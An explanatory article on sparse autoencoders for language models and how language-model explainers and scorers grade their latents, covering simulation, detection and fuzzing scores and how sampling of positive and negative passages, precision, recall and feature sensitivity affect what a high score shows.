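# Automated interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders, and the case for random-model controls

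## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how does a language model grade its features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can examine one at a time. Each part, called a latent, is one unit of the SAE. A single SAE can have millions of latents, far too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. An explainer model receives text on which a latent is active and writes a short description of the latent. A scorer, often the same model with a different prompt, then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active. The better the predictions, the higher the latent's automated interpretability (autointerp) score.

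### Superposition, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and updates by adding its output. Each layer contains a block of neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and the activation of a neuron is a single number.

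Studying such a network one neuron at a time, by noting what text activates each, works for some neurons but fails for many because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. We therefore learn very little about a text from knowing that it activates this neuron.

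One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is anything the network is thought to represent, such as the fact that a passage is in Korean. Under superposition, each feature has a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of neurons, rather than its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so the directions of several thousand features must overlap, and each active feature slightly interferes with reading the others. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, note that a network benefits from this arrangement only if the features are sparse, meaning absent from most text. The interference then stays small because few features are active at the same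 token. On this account, a polysemantic neuron is one that contributes to the directions of many features.

Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks consist of such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The answer affects what a high autointerp score can prove.

### How the autoencoder works

If superposition is real, the task is to recover the directions from the activations. Let x be the activation vector at one token, taken for example from the residual stream after a chosen layer. The SAE computes two things:

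z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a weight matrix, W_enc, adds a vector of constants, b_enc, and applies the function f. In the simplest design, f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the result, z, is one latent's activation at this token. The decoder then computes x̂, a reconstruction of x, by multiplying each column of its weight matrix, W_dec, by the corresponding latent's activation, summing the results, and adding a constant vector, b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary.

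An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer. An SAE does the reverse, since z usually has many more entries than x. Bricken and colleagues took activations from a layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on them. With so many latents the rebuilding alone would be easy and would reveal nothing, and for that reason the training also pushes most entries of z to zero. The standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

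loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by λ, a constant the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Designers usually hold the dictionary directions at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. The TopK design has no sparsity penalty. Instead, it keeps the k largest entries of z at each token and sets the others to zero.

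An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active at one token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) lists L0 values between 30 and 66, depending on the layer, for a set of SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the open model Gemma 2 9B. In these SAEs, fewer than one latent in a thousand is active at a typical token.

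To measure the reconstruction, researchers often use explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation vector, and the sums run over many tokens. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. Lowering L0 tends to lower explained variance, and for a long time researchers judged new designs mainly by how much variance they explained at a given L0.

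Neither number measures whether a person could make sense of the latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE, which could in theory reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent each time but would teach nobody anything about the network. The loss has no term for interpretability either, so researchers have to measure it separately.

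### From passages to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in use today, which was first developed for neurons. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAE latents a few months later. Paulo and colleagues, in work first released in 2024, added tests that take less compute. All versions follow the same steps, and the figures below come from Paulo and colleagues.

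1. Researchers run the network and the SAE over a large body of text and record where each latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, about 15% of the latents never became active on this sample, and a latent without examples cannot receive a description.
2. They show the explainer some of the passages on which the latent was active: 40 of them, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens between double angle brackets and the strength of each activation listed underneath.
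3. The explainer returns a short description, such as "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence".
4. The scorer receives the description together with held-out passages, which the explainer has not seen. It does not receive the activations. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages on which the latent was active, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 100 on which it was not. A comparison of the scorer's answers with the real activations gives the latent's score.
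5. Researchers repeat this for a sample of latents and take the average as the score of the whole SAE.

The versions differ mainly in what they ask the scorer to do in the fourth step.

In simulation, the original task, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent is active at every token. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the 2023 procedure. GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts from the text on which a neuron was most active (its top-activating examples) and wrote a description. It then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of other excerpts, using whole numbers from 0 to 10. These test excerpts were either five random ones or a mixture of five random and five top-activating ones. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a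 negative value means one tends to fall where the other rises.

OpenAI reported in a summary of its work, published under the same title, that GPT-4 had described and scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. SAE latents scored higher on average, but some still scored poorly. Cunningham and colleagues list scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19 for five latents taken in the dictionary's arbitrary order.

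Simulation takes a lot of compute, because the scorer must produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that much of this precision is unnecessary for an SAE. A latent is inactive almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activation is the difference between on and off. A good description should therefore, above all, separate passages where the latent is active from those where it is not. They proposed several tests of this, two of which have become common.

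In detection, the scorer reads passages and classifies each by whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer labels the passage as correctly or incorrectly marked. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind both tests, described an early version in July 2024. For fuzzing, it took 70 passages on which the latent was active, then marked the active tokens in 50 of them and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other 20. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation.

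Both tests produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers can score in several ways. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It is misleading when one kind of passage is much more common than the other, because a scorer can then do well by always giving the more common answer. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the scorer's accuracy on activating passages with its accuracy on the others. Both measures give 0.5 for guessing when the two kinds are equally common. If the scorer gives a probability for each answer, researchers can also compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example receives a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect scorer gets 1, and the calculation doesn't require a cut-off between "yes" and "no".

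A description of a latent can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every case where the latent is active but also many where it isn't. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't". A test that contains only passages that activate the latent can detect the narrow description but will tend to miss the broad one.

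### One latent through the three tasks

This example uses an invented latent and invented numbers. The latent is active on the name of a month when the month is part of a date, and occasionally it is weakly active on the day number that follows. The explainer receives only examples containing dates and returns the description "names of months", which is slightly too broad.

For simulation, the scorer receives two passages of five tokens each. In "She left on March 14" the real activations are 0, 0, 0, 8, 2. The scorer uses the description to predict 0, 0, 0, 10, 0. The correlation over these five tokens is 0.97. In "A cold March wind blew" the month is not part of a date, so the real activations are all zero, but the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. The correlation over all ten tokens is 0.62.

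For detection, the scorer reads eight passages, and the latent is active in four of them. It gives those four probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40. It gives the others 0.93, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, where the 0.93 is for the passage about the cold March wind. With a cut-off at 0.5, six of the eight answers are right, so the accuracy is 0.75. The AUROC compares every activating passage with every non-activating one. The activating passage has the higher probability in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81.

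For fuzzing, the scorer is given the four activating passages with the active tokens marked. It accepts three and rejects one because the marked tokens include the number 14, which is not the name of a month. It is then given four more passages containing dates, with arbitrary words such as "left" marked, and correctly rejects all four. The two rates are 0.75 and 1, which average to a balanced accuracy of 0.88.

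| Task | What the scorer decides | Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the latent is at each token | Correlation | 0.62 |
| Detection | Whether the latent is active in the passage | Accuracy | 0.75 |
| Detection | The same, with probabilities | AUROC | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marks are on the right tokens | Balanced accuracy | 0.88 |

The same description of the same latent received four different scores. The fuzzing score is the highest because the fuzzing test doesn't include the passage about the cold March wind. Every passage in that test contains a date, and the wrongly marked words are obviously not months.

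Real latents show larger gaps between scoring methods. Paulo and colleagues report a latent whose description begins "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" and which scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. The scorer could easily distinguish a marked link from marked ordinary text, but it could not predict which parts of a link activated the latent. Another latent, described as verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, because such verbs occur in almost any passage. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. An "autointerp score" therefore means little unless the scoring task is specified.

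The tasks have changed little since. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still computes simulation scores on the 0-to-10 scale, with Google's Gemini Flash as the scorer. Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse latents and their descriptions, reports a fuzzing score labeled *eleuther_fuzz*, which it computes as balanced accuracy. Unlike the July 2024 version, Neuronpedia's version puts the wrong marks on random tokens in passages where the latent is not active at all. This probably makes the test easier, because the scorer can reject such a passage based on its subject matter alone.

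### The average, and three claims that rest on it

Researchers usually use the average score across latents to compare one SAE, or one method, with another. In an early comparison, Cunningham and colleagues scored SAE latents, the network's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. They used 150 directions for each. The SAE had the highest average, but its advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

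SAEBench, a suite by Karvonen and colleagues, makes this kind of comparison routine. It contains more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, in several sizes and at several levels of sparsity, and evaluates them on eight metrics, including a detection-type autointerp score. For each SAE, the suite samples 1,000 latents, and GPT-4o-mini writes the descriptions and judges the test passages. The suite tests each latent on 14 passages: ten random ones, two of the top-activating ones, and two sampled with a probability that increases with activation strength. The score is plain accuracy, so if the latent is inactive in all ten random passages, a scorer that always answered "no" would get 10 out of 14, or 71%. A SAEBench score of 0.8 is therefore a weaker result than a balanced accuracy of 0.8. This doesn't affect comparisons within the suite, since the test is the same for every SAE, but comparing the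 scores directly with those in other papers would be misleading.

When researchers report that one SAE has a higher average score than another, they may be making any of three claims. These claims are easy to confuse, and the score supports some better than others.

The most modest claim is that the descriptions are accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives a strict version of this claim, in which a neuron is active on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. An autointerp score is direct evidence of accuracy, but only for the passages tested, and the choice of passages can change the score considerably.

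An accurate description does not guarantee that a latent is understandable, in the sense that a person could grasp it as a single idea. Among the five latents that Cunningham and colleagues print, the highest score, 0.57, went to one that GPT-4 described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. The description predicts the activations fairly well, but the latent still looks like a mixture of unrelated things. Conversely, an understandable latent may score low because the explainer described it poorly. OpenAI notes that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did, and that a neuron might represent a concept for which people have no word.

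The most ambitious claim, and the one that gives interpretability research its purpose, is that the SAE has found something the network learned. Bricken and colleagues say that a good decomposition should, among other things, let researchers show that the network has learned certain properties of the data and uses them to produce its output. The autointerp score is weakest as evidence for this claim, because it measures only the match between text and activations. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might serve to capitalise the next word or to count sentences, and the description "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

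Text and activations can match even if the network has learned nothing. Before training begins, a program sets the network's weights to random numbers, a step called random initialisation. The network then has the complete architecture of a language model and turns any text into activations, but it has not yet learned from any data. Researchers can train an SAE on those activations and score its latents by simulation, detection or fuzzing, using the same steps as for a trained network. Whatever the score, the latents cannot represent anything the network learned.

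## How does the choice of examples raise or lower a score?

An autointerp score, for a trained network or a random one, depends heavily on which passages researchers choose. They choose the passages the explainer uses to write a description, the positives (test passages on which the latent is active), and the negatives (test passages on which it is inactive). Each of these choices can raise the score of a poor description. Much early work took the positives from the strongest activations and the negatives at random, and both practices raise such a score.

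### A latent for dollar amounts

Suppose a latent is active in 1,000 of the 1,000,000 passages in a corpus. The 100 passages that activate it most strongly all mention dollar amounts, as do 270 of the other 900 active passages and 9,990 (1%) of the inactive ones. An explainer that reads only the strongest passages will probably describe the latent as "dollar amounts". Suppose also that the scorer applies this description without error, answering "yes" to every passage that mentions a dollar amount and "no" to every other passage.

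With the same latent, description and scorer, balanced accuracy falls from 0.995 to 0.68 when the positives come from all 1,000 active passages instead of the strongest 100. The scorer accepts all of the strongest 100 but only 37% of the full set, and it rejects 99% of randomly chosen negatives in both tests.

A description's recall is the share of active passages that fit it, here 370 of 1,000, or 37%. Its precision is the share of fitting passages on which the latent is active, here 370 of 10,360, or about 3.6%. Using "dollar amounts" to predict this latent across the whole corpus would therefore produce 27 false positives for every true positive. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this low precision because it gives active and inactive passages equal weight, although the corpus has 999 inactive passages for each active one.

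The general relation is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of passages on which the latent is active, r is the recall, and f is the share of inactive passages that the scorer wrongly accepts. When π is as small as 0.001, f has to be tiny. For the precision to reach one half in this example, f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,700. A test with 100 random negatives is too small to detect the difference reliably, since a scorer with the higher error rate would still make no mistakes in more than a third of such tests.

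"Sampling across the whole range of activations" can mean two things. Researchers can rank the active passages by strength and draw equal numbers of positives from each tenth, which gives a score of 0.68 again. Or they can divide the scale of activation strength into equal intervals and draw equal numbers from each. If the strongest 100 passages fill the upper half of that scale, half of the positives come from them, and the score is 0.82.

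The choice of negatives matters as much. Hard negatives are inactive passages that resemble the active ones, in this case by mentioning dollar amounts. If they make up half of the negatives, the scorer wrongly accepts just over half of all negatives.

| Source of the positives | Random negatives | Half random, half hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 100 passages | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Equal intervals of activation strength | 0.82 | 0.57 |
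| All active passages | 0.68 | 0.43 |

One description of one latent can thus score anywhere from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, before any chance variation from redrawing the passages.

### What the explainer reads

In *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of early research on the method, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that OpenAI got better descriptions by showing the explainer examples that strongly activated a neuron than by showing it random ones. OpenAI ran its network on 50,000 texts and used the 20 that most activated a neuron for the explainer's examples. Strong examples are convenient because they often share an obvious pattern, but that pattern may not hold for the rest of a latent's activity.

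Paulo and colleagues measured the effect on SAE latents by choosing the explainer's examples in three ways: from the strongest activations only, at random from all active passages, and in equal numbers from different parts of the activation ranking. They then tested every description on positives from each decile of the ranking.

| Explainer's examples | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
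|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Spread over the ranking | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The differences are small, partly because two kinds of error offset each other. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive passages, but they lost the most accuracy on weakly active ones, where all descriptions did worse. Embedding scoring, which takes less compute, reversed the order. It uses a small model to turn the description and the passages into vectors, and the score measures how well their similarity separates active passages from inactive ones. The strongest examples gave the best median score, 0.70, against 0.66 and 0.68 for the others.

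The choice can matter far more for individual latents. One latent's strongest examples led to a description about buffers (things that separate or protect), which scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. Examples from the whole distribution led to a description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.95 and 0.93. For another latent, the strongest examples worked better. They led to a description about food and events involving food, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from the whole distribution led to a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. Descriptions assigned to latents at random had a median score of 0.51.

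So neither kind of sample is reliable for every latent. One solution is to have the explainer write a description from each and keep the one that scores higher, as long as the final score comes from a fresh set of passages. The test also has to include weak activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that if the positives came only from the strongest examples, the test would not reveal the shortcomings of descriptions based on those examples.

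### Strong activations and typical ones

The strongest activations can make a unit look simpler than it is. Bricken and colleagues say that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when judged only by their top-activating examples, and that the mixture of meanings becomes visible at weaker activations. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related effect in BERT, an earlier language model, and named it the "interpretability illusion". They found that a neuron's top sentences could suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another.

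The BERT result shows that the choice of corpus is also a problem, because a description can fit every strong activation in one corpus and still fail on other text. OpenAI likewise warns that the descriptions its own method produces only record correlations, so one with a high score could do very poorly on text unlike the text it was tested on.

Bricken and colleagues looked beyond the top examples by dividing the range between zero and each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals. One author formed a hypothesis about each of 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. He then rated how well 412 intervals from these units fitted the hypotheses, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so the advantage of latents did not depend on looking only at the top examples. But the stronger intervals fitted the hypotheses better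 than the weaker ones.

A latent for Arabic script shows how large the change can be. Arabic tokens are 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. Their share is 98% where the activation is above 5 and 25% where the latent is barely active. A test limited to strong activations would make the latent look like an almost perfect detector, although about one in five of its active tokens is not Arabic.

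Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's direction may lie at a slight angle to that of the feature it should match. The latent would then respond strongly to the right feature and weakly to other things. If so, a poor fit for weak activations is evidence about the SAE's quality, and a test that leaves them out discards that evidence.

Equal intervals of activation strength still over-represent strong activations when weak ones greatly outnumber them, as in the dollar example. They are useful for finding the strengths at which a description fails, but averaging over them does not give the description's accuracy on a typical active passage.

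### Mixing strong and random passages

Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons why OpenAI scored neurons on a mixture of random and top-activating excerpts as well as on random excerpts alone. Neurons tend to activate rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain too little activity to test a description. A polysemantic neuron may also have no simple description, and the top-activating excerpts let researchers see how the method would perform if that problem were solved. Scores on random excerpts were generally low and fell with depth in the network. Scores on the mixture were higher, though neurons in layer 10 still averaged only 0.147.

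Mixing passages with high and low activations can inflate a description's score, because correlation depends both on telling passages apart and on predicting which tokens within a passage are more active. Suppose a direction is highly active throughout a list of numbers. At four tokens of the list its activations are 7, 9, 7, 9, and the scorer predicts 9, 9, 7, 7. At four tokens of an ordinary passage the activations are 0, 2, 0, 2, and the scorer predicts 2, 2, 0, 0. Within each passage the correlation is zero. Over all eight tokens it is 0.92, because the scorer correctly predicts higher activations for the list than for the other passage.

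This happens in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, where some of the network's own coordinates stay high throughout passages that consist largely of numbers. Descriptions of these coordinates separated such passages from the rest without explaining any of the variation inside them. In a 2023 comparison, SAE latents scored higher than the coordinates on strong passages and on random passages separately, but had no advantage on a mixture of the two. The coordinates' mixed scores were raised by descriptions that captured only a coarse difference between passages.

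Most SAE latents are too sparse to stay active through a whole passage, but the mixture has a related weakness for them. As Bricken and colleagues note, a sparse latent is inactive in most random samples, so the mixture mainly tests whether the scorer can distinguish the latent's largest activations from zero. Intermediate activations go largely untested. Sampling positives across the range of activations addresses this, and is now established practice in at least some tools. Neuronpedia, for example, draws the active passages for its fuzzing score from different quantiles, or ranked portions, of the activation distribution.

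### Negatives that expose a broad description

Better positive examples don't reveal that a description is too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". A test can catch this error only if it includes an excerpt containing "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains that year, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the description can get a perfect score.

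The researchers therefore tested for errors in both directions. They sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from the top 0.6% by simulation score, all of which scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active there. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the description.

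The average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons were inactive on about a third of the wording that fitted their descriptions. The average recall was 0.50, so about half of the wording that activated them did not fit. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions did contain information, since randomly paired neurons and descriptions scored zero on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, while the real pairs averaged 0.56.

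The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, so among these neurons a higher simulation score did not indicate a better description. This shows that a high score is a poor guarantee of a good description, but it does not show that simulation scores are uninformative over their full range, because all of these neurons had scored 0.8 or more. The precision of 0.64 was measured on sentences written for the test and could differ on a natural corpus.

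Researchers can write new sentences as informative negatives or look for hard negatives in the corpus. Of the 60 examples on which Bricken and colleagues tested each description, 20 contained a token that strongly activates the latent, but in a different context. For a latent that is active on "the" in text about machine learning, the test would include "the" in text about other subjects. The description "the word 'the'" would be less likely to pass this test than one with random negatives.

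Paulo and colleagues explain that random negatives become less useful as latents become more specific. Most of the latents they studied are active in less than 0.1% of the data, and a random passage is unlikely to contain the token a given latent responds to, so the test cannot show whether the latent responds to that token everywhere or only in one setting. They suggest using latents with similar dictionary directions to find counterexamples, and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions failed to distinguish a latent from its close neighbours. EleutherAI had already described its own tests as biased toward recall for this reason, and expected the problem to worsen in larger SAEs.

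However, hard negatives make scores harder to compare. In the dollar example, raising the proportion of hard negatives from zero to a half lowers the score by about 0.25, and the method gives no basis for choosing the proportion. Negatives taken from neighbouring latents would also tend to be harder in a large dictionary, where the neighbours are closer together. An SAE could then score worse because its latents represent finer distinctions. To compare SAEs fairly, researchers would need to choose negatives by the same rules for each one, and ideally report results for random and hard negatives separately.

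### When the latent misses its own subject

Precision can be low because the description is too broad or because the latent is patchy, meaning that it is active on some passages about its subject and inactive on others for no apparent reason. The Arabic latent, for example, is inactive on several instances of "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent is active instead. Rewriting the description can fix the first problem but not the second, at least not without making the description unnaturally complicated.

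In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested latents without using descriptions of them. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts on which it was active, ten of them top-activating and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini read these and wrote ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active. This is close to the precision of a description, except that the new texts are based on examples instead of a description. In preliminary tests, adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because such descriptions were sometimes too general.

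They applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of the open model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of the 1,347 latents with an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.24. Some latents had high sensitivity but a low autointerp score. Most of these looked interpretable on inspection, which suggests that their autointerp scores were too low.

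Some of the texts GPT-4.1-mini wrote failed to activate the latent, but bad writing is unlikely to explain most of these failures. Human judges compared new texts with a latent's real examples, without knowing where each new text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The judges saw only 62 of the failed texts, and only latents with high autointerp scores.

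On these numbers, about 6% of the high-scoring latents miss at least half of the texts they should catch. The share among all latents could well be higher, because the filters Tian and colleagues used probably favoured simpler latents. They left out latents that were too rare to supply 15 examples and latents that often stopped being active when the surrounding text was cut short. These filters removed almost four-fifths of the latents in the million-latent SAE.

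One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. An SAE may have a latent for mathematics and another for algebra. Because training rewards it for using few latents at a time, it can learn to leave the mathematics latent inactive whenever the algebra latent is active. The top examples of the mathematics latent will still look coherent, and a description based on them will not show that algebra is missing.

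Tian and colleagues also found lower average sensitivity in wider SAEs, which have more latents. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, examined a similar decline in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents at each token. They used paraphrases instead of freely written texts, and counted a latent as sensitive if it stayed active when the same meaning appeared in different words. On layer 8 of GPT-2, as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and k grew with it, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones.

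The researchers then varied dictionary size and k separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while the averages for the three dictionary sizes all lay between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so an evaluation based on reconstruction would have ranked the less reliable SAEs higher. The decline that Tian and colleagues saw may still have a different cause, since many of their SAEs were not TopK SAEs and some were far larger.

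A paraphrase is a stricter test than a new text on the same subject, and it is sometimes unfair, because a latent for the word "stop" should become inactive when the paraphrase uses "halt" instead. Huang and colleagues accept that some latents encode wording, and treat sensitivity as a measure of reliability rather than of meaning. They also raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction, by adding a training objective that rewards the SAE for ranking a passage's active latents above their closest competitors in the paraphrase.

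### Reporting precision and recall

When a test samples passages unevenly, researchers can correct the score by weighting each passage according to how common its kind is in the corpus. Bricken and colleagues tried this method, which they called importance scoring, and found it principled but awkward. Their latents were typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all the weight went to the random examples, where the latents were hardly ever active. Many latents then scored close to zero. Even a low false-alarm rate reduced the score heavily, and the method favoured overly restrictive descriptions, because a scorer can do well by predicting zero almost everywhere.

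The same is true of the dollar example. Over the whole corpus, the correlation between mentioning a dollar amount and activating the latent is 0.11. The figure is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the description misses most of the active passages, covers too many inactive ones, or does both.

Reporting precision and recall separately does reveal this, and each needs its own sample. For recall, researchers can randomly sample passages that activate the latent and count how many fit the description. For precision, they can search the corpus for passages that fit the description and count how many activate the latent. The search takes a lot of compute if a language model has to read the whole corpus, and a simpler filter, such as a keyword search, may miss passages that fit in less obvious ways. Researchers can instead use sentences written to fit the description, but they would then be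 measuring precision on artificial text.

### Are weak activations only noise?

One argument for using top-activating examples is that weak activations deserve less attention. An SAE is an approximation, and its small activations may be interference that has little effect on the network. If so, testing a description against them penalises it for failing to explain noise.

Some evidence supports this. In the one-layer network that Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, and most of the Arabic latent's total activation falls on Arabic text. They add that for deeper networks the argument rests on conjecture. The results of Huang and colleagues also suggest that marginal activations are fragile. Latents barely inside the top k dropped out 94.1% of the time when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above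 the cut-off.

Researchers who care about activation strength can weight the active passages by strength instead of ignoring the weak ones. Suppose the dollar latent's average activation is 10 on its strongest 100 passages and 1 on the other 900, whether or not those passages mention dollars. Passages that mention dollar amounts then account for 67% of its total activation, compared with 37% of its active passages. If the average on the other 900 is 3, the share of total activation falls to 49%. Many weak activations can add up to a large part of what a latent contributes.

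Weak activations can also have a pattern. The latent for buffers had one that its strongest examples did not show, and the wider description scored much higher. Bricken and colleagues also compared a latent for DNA sequences with a simple automatic test for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The two often disagreed where the latent was weakly active. In all but two of the disagreements that the researchers displayed, the latent had correctly activated on DNA that the test missed because it was written in a slightly different form, for example with a space in it. The latent for food supports the reply better, since examples from its whole range only confused the explainer. Weak activations seem to be noise for some latents but not for others, so this needs testing for each latent.

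The reply also doesn't address precision or sensitivity. The latent is inactive on all 9,990 of the passages that mention dollar amounts without activating it, so they are not weak activations. In the sensitivity test, Tian and colleagues modelled their new texts mainly on top-activating examples, and some high-scoring latents still did not activate on most of the new texts.

To test whether weak activations are noise, a researcher can set every activation below a threshold to zero, then measure how much worse the SAE's reconstruction becomes and how much worse the network predicts text when it runs on that reconstruction. If little changes, the weak activations were not needed, and it is fair to leave them out of the score. For the dollar latent, a threshold that removed the 900 passages with the weakest activations would raise the recall of "dollar amounts" from 37% to 100%. It would also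 lower the precision from 3.6% to about 1%, because the latent would be active on only 100 of the 10,360 passages that mention a dollar amount.

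## Do high scores mean that people understand the features, or that the features matter to the model?

Better test passages make an autointerp score stronger evidence that the descriptions are accurate. They don't show whether people can understand the latents, because no person takes part in the scoring. They also don't show whether the SAE has found something the network learned, because nothing the network computes after the SAE's layer affects the score. Researchers have tested the first question by comparing scores with human judgements, and the second by changing the latents' activations to see how the network's output changes.

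### Testing latents without descriptions

A low score can reflect a poor description instead of an unclear latent, as with one description of Paulo and colleagues' food latent. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that researchers can avoid this ambiguity by testing latents without describing them. They also question whether an interpretable latent's meaning must fit in a short phrase. They define a latent as interpretable if a person can distinguish passages that activate it from passages that don't.

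Their main test is intruder detection. An evaluator, either a person or a language model, reads five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The four passages have their active tokens marked, and the intruder has randomly chosen tokens marked. For a latent that responds to units of measurement, the four might mention 2,000 kg of steel or 10 tons of wheat, while the intruder is about a dog. The latent's score is the share of tests in which the evaluator picks the intruder, averaged over the deciles of the activation ranking. Random guessing would give a score of 20%.

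Example embedding, a test that takes less compute, is a version of embedding scoring that compares passages with one another instead of with a description. For a new passage that activates the latent, it measures how much closer the passage is, on average, to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. For a new non-activating passage, it measures how much closer the passage is to non-activating passages than to activating ones. It summarises the results as an AUROC.

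Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves on 105 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. This is evidence that latents are understandable, since two people could see a pattern in most of them without reading a description, although the same two people designed the test.

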